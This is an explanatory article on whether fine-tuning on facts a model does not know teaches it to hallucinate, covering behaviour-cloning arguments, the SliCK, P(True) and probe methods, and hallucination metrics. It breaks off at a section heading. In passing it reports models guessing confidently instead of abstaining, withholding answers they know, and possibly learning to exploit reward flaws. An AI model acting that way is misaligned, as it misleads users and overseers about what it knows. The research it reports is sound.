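# Training-data knowledge and factual hallucination in language models

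## What is the claimed link between training knowledge and hallucination?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes state falsehoods as fluently as truths, and researchers call these errors hallucinations. According to one explanation, in circulation since at least 2021, they come partly from the step in which developers turn a raw language model into an assistant by training it to imitate good answers. Some of those answers contain facts the model never learned, and imitating them may teach it to answer whether or not it knows the fact.

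That claim is stronger than the observation that models make mistakes when they lack information, though people often confuse the two. Distinguishing them requires a rough understanding of how the training works.

### From next-token prediction to answering questions

A language model assigns probabilities to text, which it handles as tokens (words or pieces of words). As Lambert (2026) explains in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, the model predicts the next token from the tokens so far and repeats that step to produce a whole passage. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous collection of text and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next more probable. The model learns facts through these adjustments. If thousands of documents mention that Paris is the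 capital of France, a model that puts "Paris" after "The capital of France is" makes fewer prediction errors, so training stores that association in the weights. The facts a model can produce from its weights alone, without documents or a search engine, are its parametric knowledge. Saying that a model "knows" a fact means only that it can produce the fact under some stated test.

A model that has only been pretrained, called a base model, is a poor conversation partner. Goldberg (2023) points out in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that it may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions, since both follow questions in real text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) addresses this by training the model to imitate answers. People or a stronger model write answers to a set of prompts, and developers continue the same next-token training on those pairs. These sets are tiny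 compared with the pretraining text. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned on 3,468 examples.

Many developers then add reinforcement learning. The model writes its own answer to a prompt and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from people's preferences between answers, usually as predicted by a second model. The model therefore learns from answers it wrote itself, whereas in SFT it learns from answers supplied by a person or another model, based on what that person or model knows.

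To study what a model knows, researchers mostly use closed-book question answering. They ask the model factual questions, such as "Where is Paris located?", without giving it documents or search, so a correct answer must either come from the model's weights or be a lucky guess.

### False about the world, or false to the document

A factual hallucination is a statement presented as fact that contradicts the real world. Becker and colleagues define the errors they study in nearly the same words. Contradicting a document that the user supplied is a different failure, and an answer can have one without the other. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the supplied text gives 2001 as the year of Google's founding, and the model answers 1998, which is correct but unfaithful to the text. Missing knowledge has little to do with this second kind of error, because the information the model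 needed was in the prompt.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reserves "hallucination" for output that is inconsistent with the training data or the prompt, rather than with the real world. For example, a model whose training data stops in September 2023 might name Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics after Paris has held the 2024 games. Under this definition the answer is outdated but not a hallucination, whereas by the real-world standard it is a factual hallucination. The *HalluLens* definition is arguably closer to the everyday idea of making things up, but it is harder to apply because outsiders seldom have the training data to check against. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that the definition shapes what a benchmark measures.

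### A gap and a mismatch

Suppose a small town called Quillbrook is in Tamsin County (both names are invented). Quillbrook appeared so rarely in the pretraining text that the base model cannot produce the county's name.

Now a user asks which county Quillbrook is in, and the model answers "Washington County". The model did not have the fact it needed, which is called a knowledge gap. The first claim is that knowledge gaps lead to wrong answers. This is close to a truism, because without the fact the model can be right only by luck. The more interesting questions are how often such gaps occur and why the model named a county instead of abstaining, which means saying something like "I don't know".

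The second claim is about fine-tuning. Suppose the fine-tuning data included a question about Quillbrook, and an annotator had correctly written that it lies in Tamsin County. The model would be trained to imitate an answer that requires a fact the base model does not know, which is a knowledge mismatch. The claim is that training on a few thousand such cases makes the model fabricate more on *other* questions, such as who founded a company or who wrote a novel.

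"Fabricate more" can mean two things. The model might name a county for some other unknown town where it would otherwise have declined to answer, or it might start giving wrong answers to questions it used to answer correctly. The original arguments are mostly about the first. Some later experiments measure the second. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the question correctly before fine-tuning, and they explicitly distinguish this from errors that come from gaps in pretraining.

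People merge the two claims because both involve obscure facts, and because a base model with many gaps in its knowledge will also have many mismatches with any given fine-tuning set. A finding that errors are most common where models' knowledge is weakest supports the first claim but does not test the second.

### The behaviour-cloning argument

The second claim goes back at least to Leo Gao's Alignment Forum post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021). Behaviour cloning trains a model to assign the highest possible probability to an expert's recorded actions, and SFT is an instance of it. Gao objected that the expert may know more or less than the model, and that the recordings do not show which.

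Gao's own example was about asking for help. A person with good common sense rarely needs to ask a common-sense question. A clone of that person will ask just as rarely, although it needs to ask more often. Having not asked, it still has to act as the person would, and the person acted on information that the clone lacks. If *h* is the missing information and *x* is the action, the best the clone can do is average over the possibilities:

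P(x) = Σₕ P(x | h) P(h)

Drawing an action from this distribution is equivalent to drawing a value of *h* from the model's own prior guesses and then acting as if the model had observed that value. In Gao's words, the model will "silently roll the dice and then pretend nothing ever happened". Suppose the model's prior for Quillbrook's county is 50% Washington, 30% Jefferson and 20% Tamsin, which is the correct answer. An annotator who knows the county writes it down, so a model that imitates the annotator faithfully names a county without hedging every time, and picks each one as often as its prior dictates. "I don't know" gets no probability, because annotators do not write it about towns they know. The model's uncertainty shows up only in how its answers vary over repeated tries, so a user who asks once sees none of it.

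In the reverse case, the model knows more than the demonstrator, and imitation trains it to ignore the extra knowledge and decide as badly as the demonstrator did. For example, if an annotator answers "I don't know" when asked which county a town is in, a model that knows the county learns to withhold it. Gao thought this less dangerous, though it could mislead people about what a model can do, and expected that a single model might show both faults in different subjects. Gao also thought reinforcement learning should help, since a consistently over- or underconfident agent collects less reward, but it creates a risk that the model learns to exploit flaws in the reward.

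Gao also treats ordinary GPT-3 as a behaviour clone of everyone whose text it trained on, so the argument implies that base models will guess confidently too. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, narrowed the argument to fine-tuning in a Berkeley lecture on 19 April 2023, which Berkeley News released as *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*.

According to the technology news site The Decoder, Schulman described the network as holding something like a knowledge graph, a web of linked facts from pretraining. Fine-tuning teaches a small function that reads from this graph and outputs tokens. If the fine-tuning data asks for the genre of *Star Wars* and the graph already contains "sci-fi", the model learns to report what is in the graph. If the data asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and "Solo" is not in the graph, the model learns to answer without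 having the answer, even though the target answer is correct. Training can also teach a model to withhold information. The people who write the data cannot avoid either problem, because they do not know what is in the graph. Schulman expected that, for the same reason, a small model trained on ChatGPT's output, as in the then-popular Alpaca recipe, would learn to follow instructions but also to hallucinate more.

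His remedy also assumed that models can tell, at least for simple questions, whether they know the answer. If they can, fine-tuning can supply examples of expressing doubt, and reinforcement learning can teach models when to express it. He admitted that the reward models of the day were badly suited to this, because they ranked answers without measuring how much worse a fabrication is than a hedge.

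Yoav Goldberg set out the argument more explicitly the same month. He limited it to knowledge-seeking questions, excluding tasks such as summarising a supplied text or writing a story. He argued that if the model knows the answer to a training question, SFT strengthens the link between the two, and with luck the habit of retrieving knowledge carries over to similar questions. If the model doesn't know the answer, it may simply memorise the pair, which is harmless but nearly useless, or it may learn more generally to produce plausible answers that it has no knowledge to support. Since nobody can sort the training questions by what the model knows, some training on unknown answers is unavoidable, and Goldberg concluded that developers must use reinforcement learning. He suggested a very high reward for correct answers, a medium-low reward for abstaining and a strong penalty for errors. *TruthRL*,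 a later training method, uses much the same scheme. Goldberg also explained how imitating another model can teach a model to withhold what it knows. A model that imitates GPT's refusals may learn to abstain on questions that it could have answered and GPT could not.

Goldberg said this argument "provably holds", which seems too strong. It depends on the model generalising from the unknown cases and not just memorising them, and only an experiment can show how much of each happens. Readers of the note soon raised this problem. One objected that if fine-tuning updates all the weights, it may simply store the new fact, as pretraining does, and then there is no reason to expect the model to learn to make things up. Another pointed to OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, co-authored by Schulman, in which the SFT models hallucinated less than both the base models and the models after RLHF. The InstructGPT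 figure counted invented information in tasks such as summarising, where the answer should come from the supplied text, so it concerns the other kind of hallucination and neither confirms nor refutes a claim about closed-book questions. The effect of RLHF on hallucination "remains debated", according to *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026).

The closest thing to evidence in that first round was *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), in which Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's output. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the resulting answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better, and the share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% for the untuned LLaMA model to 98% or more. But accuracy fell on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions.

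| Training data | 7-billion-parameter model | 13-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mix of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT answers to questions like those in the test | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT itself scored 31. From results like these, Gudibande and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mainly trains a model to extract knowledge it already has. They suggested that developers may therefore want to keep new knowledge out of fine-tuning, and so avoid imitating better models, because fine-tuning on new knowledge trains the model to guess.

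The first two rows fit that advice, but the third fits it badly, because the targeted answers also came from a model that knew more than LLaMA, yet they raised accuracy. Nobody had sorted either data set into facts that LLaMA knew and facts that it did not, so the extent of the mismatch in each is unknown. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the drop in the second row to the difference between chatty training data and a terse benchmark. Their paper shows convincingly that a model can pick up an expert's manner without the expertise. It conjectures that the unknown facts did harm but does not test this.

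### What the conjecture predicts

If a base model knows every answer in a fine-tuning set, two rules fit the set equally well: "always answer" and "answer when the fact is available". If it knows only half the answers in a second set of the same size and format, only "always answer" fits. The conjecture therefore predicts that the model will fabricate more after training on the second set, even on questions that appear in neither. This should extend to other kinds of fact, so training on unfamiliar facts about towns should also increase fabrication about authors. Replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" should help, because then only "answer when the fact is available" fits. The harm should depend on both the model and the data, so a set that is safe for a model that knows a great deal should harm one that knows less.

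(It does *not* follow that a model trained only on known facts will abstain when it should. The first set leaves both rules open.)

The clearest evidence against the claimed link would be finding that hallucination doesn't change when the share of unknown facts in the training data varies and everything else stays fixed. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested for this in a controlled experiment in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). It would also count against the link if the effect disappeared when comparing questions of equal difficulty or models of equal size. Guessing might also have a different source, such as benchmarks that reward it, as Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025).

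The conjecture could also be wrong even if the predicted harm appears, because the harm could have a different cause. If the model is learning a habit of answering, what the unfamiliar names look like should not matter. Kaplan and colleagues found that it greatly affects how many known facts the model gets wrong, which suggests that new facts interfere with similar old ones. So a rise in errors on facts the model used to know is weaker support for Gao and Schulman than it first appears. Their argument is about what a model does when it lacks a fact, so the more direct test is whether training on unknown facts makes it answer such questions more often instead of abstaining.

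## How do studies measure what a model knows and how often it fabricates?

To run that test, researchers have to sort facts into those the base model knows and those it doesn't, then count how often the trained model fabricates. They can't look up a fact in a model's weights, so they infer what it knows from the answers it gives, the answers it accepts, or its internal activations as it reads. These methods give conflicting results for many facts. Fabrication counts can also mislead, because a model can improve its score by declining more questions without getting any better at answering them.

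### SliCK: sampling the model's answers

Before their fine-tuning experiment, Gekhman and colleagues used a method they called SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge) to label about 80,000 training questions as known or unknown to the base model, Google's PaLM 2-S. The questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset of questions such as "Where was [person] born?" built from entries in the Wikidata knowledge base.

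SliCK puts four solved questions of the same kind before each test question so that a base model will answer it. For example, the prompt about the occupation of Ron Konopka, a geneticist, first gives the occupations of four other people: film director, actor, philosopher and politician. The choice of examples affects the answer, so SliCK uses ten prompts for each question, with different random examples.

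For each prompt, the model produces one greedy answer, choosing the most probable token at every step, and 16 sampled answers, drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities. This yields 10 greedy and 160 sampled answers per question, and more than 15 million answers for the whole dataset. SliCK computes P-correct, the share of answers that exactly match the recorded answer, separately for the greedy and sampled answers, and uses the two values to determine the category.

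| Category | Rule | Question (recorded answer) | Some of the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Every greedy answer is right | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | Greedy: Ernest Holmes each time |
| MaybeKnown | Some greedy answers are right | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | Greedy: Belmopan, Punta Gorda |
| WeaklyKnown | No greedy answer is right, but at least one sampled answer is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | Greedy: film director, actor. Sampled: musician, journalist |
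| Unknown | None of the 170 answers is right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | Greedy: Louisiana, New Mexico. Sampled: Washington, Texas |

About 36% of EntityQuestions were Unknown to this model, 17% were WeaklyKnown, 23% MaybeKnown and 24% HighlyKnown. The last three categories all count as Known, so one right answer in 170 is enough to make a question Known.

Exact matching can mark correct answers wrong. In the Benedict example, a model that answered "Minnesota" would have scored zero, even though Hubbard County is in Minnesota. Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 answers that had failed the exact match and found that 90 were wrong, 6 were paraphrases of the right answer and 4 were more or less specific than the recorded one. Counting the latter 10 answers as wrong underestimates what the model knows.

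Limited sampling can also miss facts that the model sometimes produces. If each sampled answer has probability *p* of being right, all 160 are wrong with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁶⁰. The samples therefore miss a fact that the model produces 2% of the time in about 4% of cases, and one that it produces 1% of the time in about 20% of cases. The formula assumes independent samples, but each group of 16 shares a prompt. If a fact comes out only after certain examples, the samples will miss it more often than the formula implies.

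The sampling temperature makes weak knowledge even harder to detect. SliCK samples at a temperature of 0.5, which squares the token probabilities and rescales them to sum to one. If the model gives three one-word answers probabilities of 65%, 30% and 5%, and the last is correct, this temperature lowers the correct answer's probability to about 0.5%. SliCK would then label the fact Unknown nearly half the time.

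Lucky guesses cause the opposite error, by the same arithmetic. A model that names one of the fifty US states at random is right 2% of the time, so it has a 96% chance of at least one correct answer in 160 tries, and SliCK will almost certainly classify the fact as Known. In the Quillbrook example, the model gives the right county, Tamsin, a 20% chance. Its greedy answer is always Washington, but about 17 of the 160 samples would be Tamsin. SliCK would therefore classify the fact as WeaklyKnown, while Gao's argument treats the model as guessing.

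How easy the answers are to guess probably affects the results for whole types of question. Only 5% of the training questions that ask which country something is located in were classified as Unknown, compared with 53% of those that ask where someone was born. The model may well know more about countries, but they are also easier to guess, because there are few of them and a name often suggests the right one. Such a guess can be right in all ten greedy answers, so even a fact classified as HighlyKnown may have been guessed.

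After fine-tuning on various data sets, the models answered at most 3.2% of Unknown test questions correctly, so Unknown seems a reliable label for facts a model can't produce. Known is a looser label, since it covers everything from firm knowledge to what may be a lucky guess. When training stopped at its best point, the models correctly answered at least 95% of the HighlyKnown questions but only 6.5% to 14% of the WeaklyKnown ones.

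SliCK varies the examples in the prompt but uses only one wording of each question. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, use a much stricter test. They ask about each fact in two phrasings and in both directions (which club a band first played at, and which band first played at that club), and count it as known only if most answers to each version are right. A fact could easily pass SliCK and fail this test. They also test separately whether the weights store the fact at all.

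Gekhman and colleagues decided against inventing facts, even though this would avoid the labelling problem because no model can know an invented fact. An invented person has an unfamiliar name as well as unfamiliar facts, whereas most new facts concern something already in the model's training data. Training a model on an invented fact about a real person, such as that Barack Obama was born in London, overwrites something it knows instead of filling a gap.

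Other researchers keep the solved examples but replace the categories with a graded unfamiliarity score. This can be the share of the base model's answers that are wrong, or a number that rises as the recorded answer becomes less probable. With a graded score, one correct answer in 160 barely changes the result. But a score based on probability is more sensitive to wording because it tests one exact string. If the recorded answer is "New York City", a model that gives "NYC" a much higher probability appears not to know the answer. Long answers also look less familiar than short ones because every extra token lowers the total probability.

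### Asking the model: P(True) and P(IK)

Another approach is to ask the model whether an answer is right. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had Anthropic's models answer a question, then showed them the question with the proposed answer and asked whether it was (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability that the model assigns to (A). Under this test, a model knows a fact if it recognises the right answer, which is often easier than producing it.

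Luck matters less here, because a model that guesses the right answer may still give it a low P(True). P(True) depends heavily on the prompt format. Without solved examples, it was poorly calibrated (answers scored at 70% were not right 70% of the time) and was near 50% for typical answers. It improved when the prompt included solved examples, and also when the prompt included five of the model's own attempts at the question.

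A model may also be biased towards answering "yes". Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises. The model answered YES every time, although half the conclusions were false. But it favoured YES more strongly when the conclusion was true. When one true and one false conclusion were picked at random, the gap between the model's YES and NO scores was larger for the true one 89% of the time. Moving the cut-off between the two answers raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. These were logic puzzles, not factual questions, but the same bias could affect P(True), which is a good reason to compare scores with each other instead of treating any score above 50% as knowledge.

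Gekhman and colleagues compared P(True) with SliCK by applying P(True) to the recorded answers and trying every possible cut-off. When the two methods labelled a similar share of questions as unknown, the fine-tuned model correctly answered many more of the questions that P(True) had labelled unknown than of those SliCK had. The researchers describe the comparison as preliminary, and it covers one model.

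P(IK), short for "probability that I know", is a model's estimate of whether it knows the answer to a question, made without seeing a proposed answer. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question in TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, they added the question to the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". They then trained the model, with an extra output attached, to predict the label from the question alone. Knowing here means that a randomly sampled answer is likely to be correct, so P(IK) is similar to P-correct but takes much less computation once the model is trained.

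P(IK) worked well on new trivia questions. When a question that the model could usually answer was paired with one that it couldn't, P(IK) was higher for the answerable one 86% of the time. The figure fell to 61% on LAMBADA, where the task is to supply the last word of a passage, unless the training data also included that task.

Some of the labels reflect lucky guesses rather than knowledge. In an example that Kadavath and colleagues credit to Owain Evans, a model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 will be right about three times in four if it picks numbers at random. P(IK) also depends on the rest of the prompt. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. This behaviour is sensible, but it means P(IK) measures parametric knowledge only if the prompt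 contains no helpful text.

A more serious worry is that P(IK) might reflect how hard a question is in general rather than whether this model knows the answer. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models of similar ability and different pretraining data. Each model predicted its own success only slightly better than the other's.

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) examined the same problem with probes, which are simple classifiers that make predictions from a model's hidden states, the numbers passing through the network as it reads. These probes predicted from the question alone whether a given model would answer correctly. Over the full test sets, probes on another model's hidden states generally did about as well as probes on the model's own, because the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. When the researchers kept only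 the questions on which two models differed, a model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5%. A model's hidden states therefore carry some information about its knowledge that another model's don't, but such a score mostly reflects how hard the question is for both models. A study that sorts facts this way may largely be sorting easy questions from hard ones.

### Probing for knowledge the model does not voice

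All these tests rely on what a model outputs or on its record of right answers. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked whether a model can hold a fact that none of its outputs reveal. They define knowledge as ranking. Take every pair made of one right and one plausible wrong answer to a question, and let a scoring method *S* give each answer a number. The degree of knowledge is

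K = (pairs in which *S* scores the right answer higher) / (all pairs)

with K = 1 for perfect knowledge. An external score uses only output probabilities, such as the chance of generating the answer, or P(True). An internal score can use hidden states. If the internal score gives a higher K than every external one, Gekhman and colleagues say that the model has hidden knowledge.

One of their real examples asks which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. These are the scores from Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models:

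| Answer | Right? | Chance of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Two right and four wrong answers make eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The model would nearly always answer "BMW", so judged by its outputs, it doesn't know the right answer. P(True) gives the right answer "Volvo Buses" a high score but gives the wrong answer "BMW Group" the same score, and a tie gets no credit. The probe scores the right answer higher in all eight pairs.

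The full study tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers, used another language model to grade them, and added the recorded answer if it wasn't among them. The probe's K was on average 40% higher than the best external score's, with gaps of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the recorded answer above every wrong one, though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. SliCK, with 160 samples, would presumably have classified most of those facts as Unknown.

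Sampling more answers would not settle the matter, because it also makes a lucky guess more likely. The models' greedy answers were right for 21% of the questions, but at least one of the collected answers was right for 44%. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that guessing could explain some of the right answers that the probe failed to pick out.

A probe can also rank the right answer first by chance. If a question has *n* different wrong answers, a random ranking does this with probability 1/(*n* + 1), which is tiny only if the samples were varied. A probe may also respond to something other than truth. This probe was trained on pairs containing the model's own correct greedy answer and a wrong answer sampled at high temperature, so it might partly have learned to detect odd-looking text.

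Several later results suggest caution about probes in general. Villuri and colleagues found that ten simple features of the visible answer text predicted the correctness of freely generated answers at least as well as hidden states did. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports that adding hidden states to output-side signals raised the chance of ranking a right item above a wrong one by only 0.2 to 6 percentage points. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states improved predictions of correctness by about 3 points or less over features of the prompt, and made them slightly worse among obscure questions. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that hidden states mainly show whether the model is recalling something, so a false answer that rests on a strong learned association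 produces hidden states much like those of a true one.

None of this refutes *Inside-Out*. Those studies mostly test whether a probe can tell right answers from wrong ones across many questions, where differences in difficulty can help it. *Inside-Out* ranks answers to the same question, so difficulty and any general lean towards "yes" are constant. The 40% figure still needs to be compared with the result from a classifier that sees only the text of the answers. Until then, it is fair to conclude that some facts labelled Unknown are in the weights, but it is unclear how many.

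In fine-tuning experiments, random labelling errors put some known facts in the unknown group and some unknown facts in the known group, which makes the groups more alike and tends to hide an effect. Guessability and difficulty are worse problems because they bias the labels in a consistent direction. If easy facts are more likely to be labelled "known", comparing the two groups partly measures the effect of difficulty.

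### Counting wrong answers

A model can answer a short factual question correctly, answer it incorrectly or give no answer, and there are several ways to turn counts of these outcomes into a score.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 40 |
| Wrong | 24 | 6 |
| Declined | 16 | 54 |
| Accuracy (right out of all questions) | 60% | 40% |
| Wrong out of all questions | 24% | 6% |
| Wrong out of questions not answered correctly | 60% | 10% |

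Model A does better on accuracy, a metric that gives a fabricated answer and an "I don't know" the same score. This doesn't matter if a model always answers, because any drop in accuracy is then an equal rise in wrong answers. Gekhman and colleagues rely on this equivalence when they use test accuracy as a stand-in for hallucination. When models can abstain, accuracy no longer measures how often they fabricate.

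The share of all questions that a model answers incorrectly measures how often users will be misled. This share can fall because the model has learned more or because it declines to answer more often, and the number alone doesn't show which.

Dividing a model's wrong answers by all the questions it failed to answer correctly, including those it declined, measures how often it gives a false answer when it doesn't give a right one. Model A failed on 40 questions and gave false answers to 24 of them, a rate of 60%. Model B failed on 60 and gave false answers to 6, a rate of 10%. Because the rate excludes right answers, it can give odd results at the extremes. A model with 95 right answers, 5 wrong and none declined has a rate of 100%, although it gave false answers less often than model B.

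This last measure is the "hallucination rate" in AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, launched it because tests with no penalty for wrong answers encourage models to attempt every question, and laboratories to train them to do so. At launch, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The company's headline index combines right and wrong answers. If each wrong answer cancels a right one, model A scores 36 and model B scores 34, so two models that behave very differently can score almost the same.

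Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51% at maximum effort, the setting at which the model reasons most before it answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard that month, at 67%.

The 51% is the share of GPT-6 Astra's failures in which it gave a false answer instead of holding back. It is not the share of all questions the model got wrong, and it doesn't measure how little the model knows. For example, MiniCPM5-1B has only about a billion parameters, so it has room for far fewer facts than the leading systems, but it had the lowest rate on the September leaderboard, 1%, because it almost never guessed.

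Comparisons between versions of a model show the same pattern. Artificial Analysis found that the hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. If accuracy had stayed at 50%, wrong answers would have fallen from about 46 to 26 per 100 questions, and the other 20 would have become abstentions.

The rate also measures guessing imperfectly. A lucky guess counts as a right answer, so it is left out of the calculation. And abstaining lowers the rate even when the model knows the answer. Suppose model B knew the answers to 20 of the 54 questions it declined. If it had answered those correctly, it would have had 60 right, 6 wrong and 34 declined, and its hallucination rate would have risen from 10% to 15%. A better way to test whether fine-tuning teaches a model to guess is to use SliCK or another test to fix a list of facts the model does not know,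 then compare how often it answers questions about them after different kinds of training.

### Scoring long answers

A biography can contain dozens of true and false statements, so FActScore, a widely used measure, breaks the text into single claims and checks each against a source such as Wikipedia. It reports the share of claims that the source supports, averaged over all answers. Whoever runs it decides how to score refusals, which contain no claims.

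Becker and colleagues count a refusal as fully supported. Under that rule, a model whose answers average 40% can raise its score to 70% by declining half the prompts, because the refusals score 100% and the remaining answers still average 40%.

Something close to this happened when they compared ordinary fine-tuning with Recall Rewrite, a method that removes claims from the training answers if the base model can't recall them when quizzed. On 500 requests for biographies, the FActScore was 34.1 after ordinary fine-tuning and 76.4 after Recall Rewrite. But refusals rose from 4 to 252, and the share of supported claims in the remaining answers rose less, from 36.0% to 56.2%.

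Excluding refusals, the mean score per biography is about 34 for ordinary fine-tuning and 52 for Recall Rewrite. If the Recall Rewrite model had declined the same number of prompts but written the rest no better than the ordinary model, its FActScore would still have reached about 67. About 33 of the 42 points gained therefore come from declining, and only about 9 from more accurate biographies. Those 9 may be partly due to selection, because the model declined mostly when asked about people the ordinary model had got wrong, leaving easier ones to write about. The total number of supported claims fell by about half, from 5,061 to 2,561. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that the higher score reflects a more cautious policy, not better writing at equal coverage.

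The same correction changes little on their other test, WildHalu, which asks about 500 real-world entities from fields such as computing and geography. Recall Rewrite raised the FActScore from 74.4 to 84.1 with only 55 refusals. Without the refusals, the score still rises from about 74 to 82.

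## Do rare facts in the pretraining data cause wrong answers?

SliCK, P(True) and probes all estimate what a model knows by examining the model itself. Researchers who have the pretraining text can instead count how often it mentions a fact. If models mostly fail on facts that the text rarely mentions, gaps left by pretraining may cause many wrong answers, whatever fine-tuning does later. But rare facts also differ from common ones in other ways, which could explain the correlation. To test whether rarity is the cause, several teams have changed the training text and retrained models on it.

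### Counting the documents behind an answer

The founding study is *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023). For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", its relevant document count is the number of pretraining documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

Kandpal and colleagues found relevant documents with entity linking, in which a program matches each name in a text to an entry in a database such as Wikidata. A plain word search for Dante would miss documents that call him "Alighieri", and one for the city of Florence would include documents about women with that name. The researchers ran the program over 2.1 terabytes of text, which took about three weeks, and recorded which documents mention each entity. They then ran it on the questions in TriviaQA and Natural Questions. If a question named several entities,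 they kept the one that most often appeared alongside the answer. They dropped questions with no relevant documents, on the assumption that the linker had failed, so the results don't cover facts that the text never mentions.

To check the counts, the researchers read one matched document for each of 300 TriviaQA questions. Only 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question. Another 27% contained something relevant, which gives the method a precision of about 60%. Some of the misses were linking errors, and others were documents that mention both entities for an unrelated reason. For example, a guide to the museums of Florence might mention Dante without saying where he was born. These errors barely change the trend if the share of matched documents that state the answer is about a third at every level of rarity. Every true count would then be a third of the measured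 one, which is a small change compared with a range of ten to ten thousand documents.

Over that range, the accuracy of BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% to above 55%. Smaller BLOOM models and the GPT-Neo family showed the same trend, on both sets of questions. (By extrapolation, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that only an impractically large model would do well on the rare facts.)

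The number of documents that mention both the question's entity and the answer might simply measure fame, since more is written about famous people. To test this, the team also counted documents that mention only the question's entity or only the answer. Both counts predicted accuracy across all the questions, but neither did among questions where the entity and the answer appeared together in fewer than five documents. If a question asks where a poet was born, having many documents about the poet doesn't seem to help when almost none of them mention the birthplace.

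### Popularity as a stand-in

Most developers don't publish their pretraining text, so Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used Wikipedia page views to estimate how often people write about something online. They built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about entities ranging from famous to obscure. The correlation between the logarithm of page views and a correct answer was about 0.1 for a small GPT-Neo model and 0.4 for GPT-3. GPT-3 answered 35% of all the questions correctly, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular entities.

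For some types of question, page views predicted little about whether models answered correctly. Models did well on questions about which country something is in, even when the subject was obscure, and they tended to say red when asked for a colour. Some of these right answers are probably guesses, as with SliCK's Known category.

In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labelled the entities in English Wikipedia, including indirect mentions such as "the team" for the Buffalo Bills, and then pretrained models of up to a billion parameters on it. Accuracy on PopQA tracked the number of passages that mention both subject and answer more closely than it tracked page views or counts of either entity alone. The billion-parameter models answered about 7% of all PopQA questions correctly, but 66% of those whose subject and answer often appear together. *Tracing Multilingual Factual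 Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports a similar link between frequency and recall in every language tested, beginning early in pretraining.

How well rarity predicts wrong answers depends heavily on what researchers count. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, counted how often short strings of words from each question occur in the 1.3 trillion tokens behind the RedPajama models. A question that the model got right had a higher count than one it got wrong only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The probabilities that the model gave its own answer predicted correctness better. Counting strings from the question is evidently a poor substitute for counting documents that connect the subject to the answer.

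Even an accurate count of how often a fact appears in the training data leaves much unexplained about whether a model will answer correctly. Gottesman and colleagues tested their model every 20,000 training steps. Between tests, it learned 8% of the facts that had appeared one to ten times in the interval and forgot roughly 5% of those that had appeared more than a thousand times. The probes in *Inside-Out* also suggested that a model may have stored a rare fact that it fails to produce.

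### Are questions about rare facts just harder?

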